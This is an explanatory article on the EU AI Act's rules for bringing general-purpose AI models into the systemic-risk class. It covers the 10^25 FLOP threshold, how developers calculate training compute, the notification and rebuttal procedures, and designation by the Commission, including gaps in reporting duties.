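# How AI models are brought under systemic-risk rules: notification by developers and designation by regulators

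## The systemic-risk class and the ways into it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and how strict those rules are depends on what people use the product for. Chapter V concerns the models inside such products. The European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act* (2025) that the law regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

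Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must produce some documentation. Developers of the most capable models must do much more, because the Act treats those models as carrying "systemic risk". Outsiders cannot always tell which models these are. A developer knows how much computation it used in training and how the model performed in tests. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models but learns much of this from the developers. The Act divides the job of classifying models between developers and the Commission.

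### The terms

Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

That definition contains no number, but the European Commission later supplied a rough one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its non-binding guidelines of July 2025, a model normally meets the definition if it can produce text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure computation). Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. The figure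 is only indicative, so a narrow model above it may not qualify, and a versatile one below it may.

The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. A company in California or Hangzhou is a provider if its model is available in the EU as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Internal use can also make a company a provider if the model is essential to a product for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that adapts someone else's model does not usually become a provider, because under the guidelines the adaptation must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

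High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the recorded capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard rises as the best models improve, so capabilities that put a model at the frontier in 2023 may not do so in 2026. The definition does not mention danger.

A systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples such as easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous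 models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

The two definitions do not fit together perfectly. If systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the best models, a middling model should not be able to pose it, however many users it has. Yet the Commission says in its answers that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Act lets the Commission classify such a model for having an equivalent impact, even if its capabilities are not equivalent.

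The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models day to day. Legally the two are the same body, because every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission.

### What classification costs a provider

Every provider has the ordinary duties in Article 53, and a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation duties if their licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and if they publish the weights (the trained parameters) and information on the model's architecture and usage. The Commission adds in its FAQ that they must not charge for the model.

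That relief ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class, and four further duties begin. *Article 55*, a page in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, lists them.

| Duty | Proprietary model outside the class | Open-source model outside the class | Systemic-risk model, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | Yes | No | Yes |
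| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
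| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess risks from the model's development, release and use. They must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment.

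For an open-source developer the step is steepest. It takes on the four new duties and loses three exemptions on the same day.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts, turns these duties into concrete measures. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security only for providers of systemic-risk models. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code; otherwise, they must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

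Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and it can be a very large share of a start-up's income. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The grounds for a fine are breaching a duty, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation, and ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

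In addition to fines, the AI Office can in serious cases ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in a client alert.

### Three routes into the class

Article 51 contains the conditions for membership and Article 52 the procedure. Together they create three routes.

1. The developer reports its own model. Once training has consumed more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and this puts it in the class. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Along with the notification the provider may send a rebuttal, arguing that this particular model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

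2. The Commission designates a model that nobody reported. If it becomes aware of a model that presents systemic risks and has received no notification, it may designate the model itself. The power takes up one sentence at the end of Article 52(1).

3. The Commission designates a model on the criteria in Annex XIII. It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The model can be far below 10^25 FLOP, so long as its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. There are seven criteria, beginning with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. A model's autonomy or its use of tools can also be decisive, the European Commission wrote in its published answers on AI agents.

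These routes differ in who has to act first. A model that crosses the computing threshold enters the class without a Commission decision, and a provider that wants it removed has to make the case. Contesting the classification does not delay the duties. According to the Commission's FAQ, if the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts, they end only when the provider learns of the decision. For a model below the threshold, the Commission normally has to act first and show that the model belongs in the class.

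The duty to notify is wider in the Act than in the Commission's account of it. Article 52(1) does not mention computation. It applies to any model that meets the first condition of Article 51, which is having high-impact capabilities, "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. Read literally, this covers a provider whose model equals the best in the world but was trained with only half the threshold's computation. The Commission's FAQ calls the condition the "compute threshold condition" and tells providers to notify when they reach the threshold. That is easier to apply, since a company can count its own FLOP but may not know how its model ranks against rivals' unreleased work. It also means that capable models trained with less computation are brought under the rules largely by designation.

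The drafters seem to have expected designation to supplement the thresholds. They wrote in a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and added designation "to complement this system". The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, whichever way they entered the class, and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

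### How the negotiators arrived at this mix

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by level of risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the legislative process, and in June 2023 Parliament voted for binding duties on every developer of what it then called foundation models. That autumn the negotiators moved towards tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

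In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the law should regulate the applications of AI and not the underlying technology. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and would at first face no sanctions. France and Germany each had a young model developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that they hoped would compete with the American companies. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a law that relied on voluntary promises for the most powerful models.

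The political agreement of December 2023 kept the tiers, the binding duties and the fines, so the three governments lost on the main point. But they got some of what they wanted in how the rules operate. Developers ordinarily show compliance by following codes of practice that the industry helped draw up, and they are the first to report that a model belongs in the upper tier. To offset this reliance on the companies, the public authority can designate models itself.

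### The timetable and the amendments of 2026

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers had little time to study the official guidance beforehand, because the Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025 and the guidelines on 18 July, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, an overview by the law firm DLA Piper.

For the first year, the duties carried no penalties. The Commission told providers who had signed the Code that it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith and work with them on the rest. Its powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. The timing also affected the routes into the class. Articles 51 and 52 are in Chapter V, so from August 2025 providers had to notify and the Commission could designate. The article on the scientific panel's alerts is among the enforcement provisions of Chapter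 IX, nearly all of which started a year later.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start using its new powers through informal exchanges with providers, called "technical compliance dialogues", and to turn to formal measures if those fail.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the EU's first large revision of the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it postponed nothing for general-purpose models and left Articles 51 and 52 as they were in 2024.

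The amendment changed one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), on codes of practice. Before, the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that gave the code general validity across the EU. Now it assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. The legislators' reason was that codes have limited legal effect anyway, because following one does not create a presumption of conformity (the legal assumption that a company is complying unless someone proves otherwise). Only harmonised European standards create that presumption. According to the European Parliament, as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. The amendment left in place a reference in Article 53 to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code.

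Outside Chapter V, the Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to many of the AI systems that a model's provider, or another company in the same group, builds on that model, as White & Case explain in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The computing threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can change it by delegated act, without new legislation, and describes the figure as "currently under review".

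## The computing threshold and how a developer calculates it

The presumption in Article 51(2) applies when a model's cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a common type for training AI, would take about a month to perform that many operations at 40% of their top speed. That was a very large project when negotiators settled the figure in 2023, but it has since become much less remarkable. xAI had 100,000 of these chips in one cluster by July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service. At the same 40%, that cluster would pass the threshold in about three days.

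### The case for counting computation

The threshold is based on scaling laws. Language models predict text more accurately as developers use more computation to train them, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that follow this pattern. Computation is less closely related to useful abilities. It gives some idea of a model's average performance over many tasks, but it is a poor guide to performance on any one of them.

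The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the practical reason that a FLOP count is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a single threshold can replace separate ones for each. The Commission gives this reason for its 10^23 criterion, but the same reasoning applies equally well to 10^25. The Commission also acknowledges that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

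The strongest point in favour of the measure is that a developer can estimate it before there is any model to test, because a large training run requires planning and reserving chips in advance. The Commission accordingly expects providers to make their estimate before the main run starts, and the reporting deadlines build on this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call computation the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can obtain it early, and outsiders can verify it. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the study for the Commission with three others.

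The estimate also takes little extra work. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, points out that providers already need to track computation to work out their energy consumption. It favors computation over the volume of training data as a measure, because the quality of data affects performance more than the quantity, but it still asks for an alternative based on capabilities.

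Checking a developer's figure from outside is harder than producing it, and for now the Commission depends largely on developers to calculate it honestly. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two independent estimates, asking cloud companies for records, looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared computation, and protecting whistleblowers. But they doubt that the Act gives the authorities access to cloud companies' data, and they expect thorough verification to require new laws or international agreements.

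### What goes into the total

According to recital 111, the total includes every activity intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run on a large amount of data), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning. In the annex to its guidelines, the Commission makes this a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of what counts and what does not.

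| Computation spent on | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns | No |
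| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Post-training, the work that follows the main run, used to be too small to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, which needed roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, post-training's share was about 20%. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training begins as work on the same model, so later updates also add to the total and can push a model over the threshold after its release. It expects the provider to keep monitoring that total.

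Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on the result, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. They would count both, but they would have excluded the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, arguing that such data resembles text written by people and that auditors cannot easily trace it. The Commission included that compute unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

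If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP and had no training in common, the resulting model counts as 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten if the developer combined them into a "mixture of experts", because the combination mostly pools abilities that the parts already had. They admit that developers could use their rule to hide computation.

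### Two ways to calculate it

The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run, in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. U is between 20% and 60% for language models, as Erben and colleagues report, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

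The architecture method starts from the model. For a large language model of the usual dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Generating text with a finished model needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token.

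A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, and Erben and colleagues advise counting only those. Such a model with a trillion parameters may therefore have a lower compute total than a dense model with 200 billion. The guidelines count operations the same way at any numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The architecture method gives

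6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is under the threshold. The hardware method would give the same answer if the developer had used 4,000 H100 chips for 66 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 66 days is about 5.7 million seconds, so the product is again 9.0 × 10^24.

Now the developer wants the model to reason better. It has the model generate 7 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, keeps the best 1 trillion, and trains on those. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP each, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected tokens uses 6 × 10^11 FLOP each, or 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This adds 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the model is now legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The total passes the threshold only because the rule on discarded data includes the 6 trillion rejected tokens. Without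 them, it would have been 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Estimates this close to the threshold are not very reliable. Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. For the model before its extra training, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, but only the central estimate decides whether the provider has to report. The choice of method can also matter. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They wanted providers to report both results and use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). If the hardware method had given 1.26 × 10^25 for the original model instead of 9.0 × 10^24, the mean would have been about 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission left the choice to the provider, who must document the method and its uncertainties.

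### When another company modifies the model

The one-third test for companies that adapt someone else's model is a rough guide to whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original computation is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The test is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute when the model is bigger. A fixed figure would have covered modest changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones. If the modifying company doesn't know the compute used to train the original model and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

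If a company's changes to a systemic-risk model meet the test, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change when it assessed the risks. In 2025, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to be this large and described the test as mainly for the future.

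A modified model can exceed the threshold without anyone having to report it. Suppose a second company takes the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP model from the example and uses another 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. Under the rough test the second company is not a provider, and the first company stayed below the threshold, so neither has to report the model. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, or designate the model itself, but it would first have to find out about the model. Measuring how much the model's behaviour changed might close this gap, and one of the six expert studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 sets out a framework for doing so.

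### Better algorithms, distillation and longer thinking

Critics of the threshold object to its reliance on a single number. The developer Cohere argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that computation is not equivalent to capability or risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, sees the threshold as a break with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on the technique a product uses. How much these objections matter depends on how quickly computation is becoming a less reliable indicator of capability.

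Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure this. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model and related it to training computation:

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

In this equation, k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would therefore need about a sixth as much computation to reach the same capability a year later, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

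At that rate, what took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year, 2.8 × 10^23 after two, and 4.6 × 10^22 after three, which is roughly the time since the political agreement on the Act. The last figure is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission ordinarily starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

The three-year figure is probably too low, since very small models seem to lack the flexibility of large ones. The sixfold rate is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which family of models they used to estimate k. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, an average across sizes may understate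 the savings near 10^25.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that this figure includes post-training. A commenter there adds that the largest models could still have exceeded 10^26, because the statement covers only "most" models. Although computation is becoming less useful as a measure of a single training run, Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

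Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one (its parent), weakens the measure further. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the parent's computation would have distorted it. The Commission does not count the parent's training toward the legal total. For example, training a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a parent with 500 billion active parameters generated 1 trillion of those tokens, and the data stays private, generating them adds 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is then 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even if training the parent took a hundred times as much.

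Small amounts of well-chosen training can also greatly improve particular skills. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original computation. Such gains may not carry over to other subjects. But a single dangerous skill could make a model a concern, and the training that produced it would add little to the FLOP total.

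The threshold also excludes computation that a model uses when it answers. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have improved results by having models generate long chains of reasoning before answering. The model in the worked example needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a thousand tokens, and a hundred times as much to write a hundred thousand. The extra tokens may allow it to solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but the computation used to generate them counts towards the training total only if the developer later trains the model on them and has not made them public.

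### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it need not rely on computation alone. It has not yet changed the threshold.

Whether better algorithms call for a lower threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to cover every model as capable as the best of 2023, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If the aim is to cover the leading models at any given time, it should follow the amount of computing used to train them, since their developers use the better algorithms too. The Act's moving standard for high-impact capabilities fits the second aim.

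Erben and colleagues used similar reasoning when they advised raising the threshold to 10^26. The training computation of notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024, and they thought that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted the authorities to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, and suggested that it could automatically equal a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. If the threshold ended up slightly too high, the Commission could still designate the models it missed.

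Anthropic's figures are a strong argument against a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, which would exclude most of the 2026 Claude models from the presumption, including some at the frontier. The company had supported 10^26 as a starting point for California's law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, the figure already in the EU's Act, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

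A review would also need to establish how many models are above the threshold. Outsiders can only estimate this number, because developers generally keep the amount of computing they use in training secret for competitive reasons. According to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

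## Notification by the developer and the right to rebut

Under Article 52(1), a provider must report a model within two weeks of the day it meets the condition for the systemic-risk class, or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. The day it becomes known usually comes earlier, and can fall before training begins.

### When the two weeks begin

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider whose estimate before the main run exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify at that point. A provider with a lower estimate must notify later if its monitoring shows that the total has passed or will pass the threshold. A provider may have to notify before it is certain, once it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to pass the threshold.

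Recital 112 explains that early notice lets the AI Office prepare for a release and start talking to the provider. It describes this as especially important for open-source models, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the weights.

The model from the worked example needed 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for its main run and another 2.0 × 10^24 to improve its reasoning. If the developer plans both stages together, its first estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and it must notify around the start of a 66-day run. If it decides on the reasoning work only after the main run, it does not have to notify before that decision.

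In the second case, the extra work takes about 15 days on the same 4,000 chips at the same rate, so a developer that notified on the last day of the two weeks allowed would have nearly finished it. The requirement to notify "without delay" therefore matters more than the two-week limit. If the developer counts the compute used to generate text as it goes, the total passes 10^25 floating-point operations after about a week, while the model is still writing out solutions and its parameters have not changed since the end of the main run.

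The duty also applies only if the developer plans to release the model. The European Commission's FAQ describes it as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that trains a larger model and keeps it for research does not have to report it. The guidelines do not settle when the two weeks begin if a developer trains a model first and decides to enter the EU later, though the day of that decision would be the natural starting point.

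### What the provider sends

Under the guidelines, the notification gives the estimated computation in FLOP to two significant figures (the Commission's example is "2.3x10^25 FLOP"). The provider also describes how it made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked exact information. The Commission does not list test results or a risk assessment among the notification's contents.

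Our developer would report 1.1 × 10^25. The rules permit an error of 30%, so the true figure could be below the threshold. But a provider cannot use that uncertainty as a rebuttal, because a rebuttal concerns the model's capabilities and risks.

### What a rebuttal has to show

Article 52(2) lets a provider submit arguments "with its notification" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Providers will usually argue that their model is less capable than the best ones and so cannot pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

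The European Commission expects evidence of what the model can do or will be able to do, including benchmark results. These may be forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques
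- the number of training examples, and how the developer selected and processed the data
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will use, and its context length (how much text it can take in at once)

The burden of proof is on the provider. The Act requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, and the Commission's guidelines add that these must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Under that standard, raising some doubt about the model's rank would not be enough. The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52 but echoes a test in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-style law for large platforms. The EU's General Court has already interpreted that test.

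The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It considers how well computation predicts the model's rank, how far the model's computation exceeds the threshold, and any forecast or measured benchmark scores.

The developer in the example is only 10% over, which helps. It could add a forecast based on the capability formula of Ho and colleagues. Compared with a rival trained on 10^26 FLOP with equally good algorithms, its model would score lower by

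0.168 × ln(10^26 / (1.1 × 10^25)) ≈ 0.37.

With better algorithms adding 0.297 a year, the model would be roughly 15 months behind the rival, or about ten months behind if the rival had used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This forecast depends heavily on the assumption that the algorithms are equally efficient. A developer with methods as efficient as Anthropic's could be much closer to the most capable models than the formula suggests. The reasoning work also weakens the developer's case because it may raise scores in mathematics or programming by far more than would be expected from an extra 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

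The guidelines name no benchmark and do not specify how far a model must trail the leading ones. They also leave open how to treat a model that leads in mathematics but trails in everything else. A developer would seem to have a fair case if its model is clearly behind on a broad set of tests, but probably not if the model narrowly misses the top scores, given the word "manifestly".

The developer may have to argue all this before it has a model to test. If it waits for test results, it has better evidence but misses the deadline. Article 52 does not provide for a second rebuttal once the results arrive, and only providers whose models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) may request a reassessment. The Commission also compares the forecast with the leading models on the day of notification, even though rivals may well release stronger ones before the developer finishes its own.

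A provider can instead concede that its model matches the most capable models and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission allows this argument in principle, but not when it rests on existing or planned safeguards. In its view, a model with such safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. A practical reason to agree is that a provider whose model left the class because of its safeguards would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them. The provider can still use its safeguards to help meet its duties under that article.

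It is hard to think of a model that would succeed on this second ground, and the Commission gives no example. It may also be difficult to distinguish a missing capability from a safeguard. Suppose a developer removes virology research from its training data. The developer could argue that the model lacks a capability because it never learned the subject, or it could describe the removal as a safety measure, which the Commission would not accept as grounds for exclusion. The first argument might be admissible, since the Commission wants information about data selection as evidence of capabilities. Even then, it would address only one of several systemic risks.

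The legislators meant rebuttals to be exceptional. In April 2026, the news service MLex reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Many will not be among the most advanced. If the threshold stays where it is, the Commission may have to correct for it through rebuttals, one model at a time.

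### While the Commission decides, and afterwards

A provider has to comply with the duties while it waits for the Commission to answer its rebuttal, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer. The Commission must hear the provider before rejecting a rebuttal, and it gives reasons for its decision whether it accepts or rejects it.

Early notification can reduce the effect. If the developer in the example notifies the Commission at the start of its main run, the Commission has more than two months before the total passes 10^25. If it accepts the rebuttal in that time, the duties might never apply to the developer. When a developer adds the reasoning stage late, the Commission has about a week before the total passes 10^25.

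If the European Commission accepts a provider's rebuttal, it will require the provider to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or are going to. The same applies if the provider's information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then replace the acceptance with a rejection, which puts the model in the systemic-risk class.

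In the example, further training that took the model to the top of the benchmarks would presumably be such a change, however little computation it used. Progress by rivals helps the developer because it raises the standard.

Even if the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model is not among the most capable, it can later designate the model under Annex XIII if it considers the model's impact equivalent to that of the most capable models.

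### The frontier model that nobody has to report

The European Commission limits the duty to notify, which Article 52(1) ties to capabilities, in two footnotes to its guidelines. Until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, it recognises only two triggers for notification. One is the 10^25 threshold, and the other is a modification of a systemic-risk model that meets the one-third test. (The footnotes give paragraph 60 as the source of that test, but it is in paragraphs 63 and 64.)

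Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP and its model matches the best in the world. The two readings lead to different results.

| | Guidelines: computation triggers the duty | Literal reading: capabilities trigger it too |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer notify? | No | Yes, within two weeks |
| If it stays silent and the Commission finds the model | The Commission can designate it under Annex XIII | The Commission can designate it for the failure to notify |
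| When the duties begin, in the Commission's account of that route | When the provider learns of the designation | When the model matched the best ones |
| Possible fine for not notifying | No | Yes |

The wording of the Act favours the literal reading, because nothing in it makes the presumption the only way to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's explanations are not consistent with its footnotes. In the non-binding summary above its online text of Article 52, it describes the trigger as "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it also tells providers to notify when they know they are developing "one of the most advanced models".

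The recital on this procedure supports the footnotes. According to the text in *Recital 112*, a page from the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the provider should notify once it knows that its model will meet "the requirements that lead to the presumption". The computing threshold is currently the only such requirement in the Act. A recital cannot override an article, but it can help a court interpret one.

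The literal reading is also hard to apply. A model might match the leading models on one benchmark in March and on another in May, and it is unclear which result would start the two-week period. Fining a company for missing the deadline would be harsh if nobody could have identified when the period began. This objection is weaker when a developer advertises its model as equal to the best, since it can hardly claim that it did not know.

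In the same guidelines, the Commission takes the view that a model counts as a systemic-risk model as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and that its provider must comply from that moment. On the narrow reading, the developer of the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model would thus have to assess and mitigate systemic risks without having to tell the Commission that the model exists.

The literal reading fits the wording of Article 52(1) better, but the narrow reading prevails in practice for now because the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its guidelines. A developer below the threshold therefore runs little risk of a fine for not reporting. Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning authoritatively.

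A delegated act that added benchmarks could close the gap, but it did not seem imminent in early 2026. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed the review of the computing threshold as a priority for the year and systemic-risk criteria as work to set aside.

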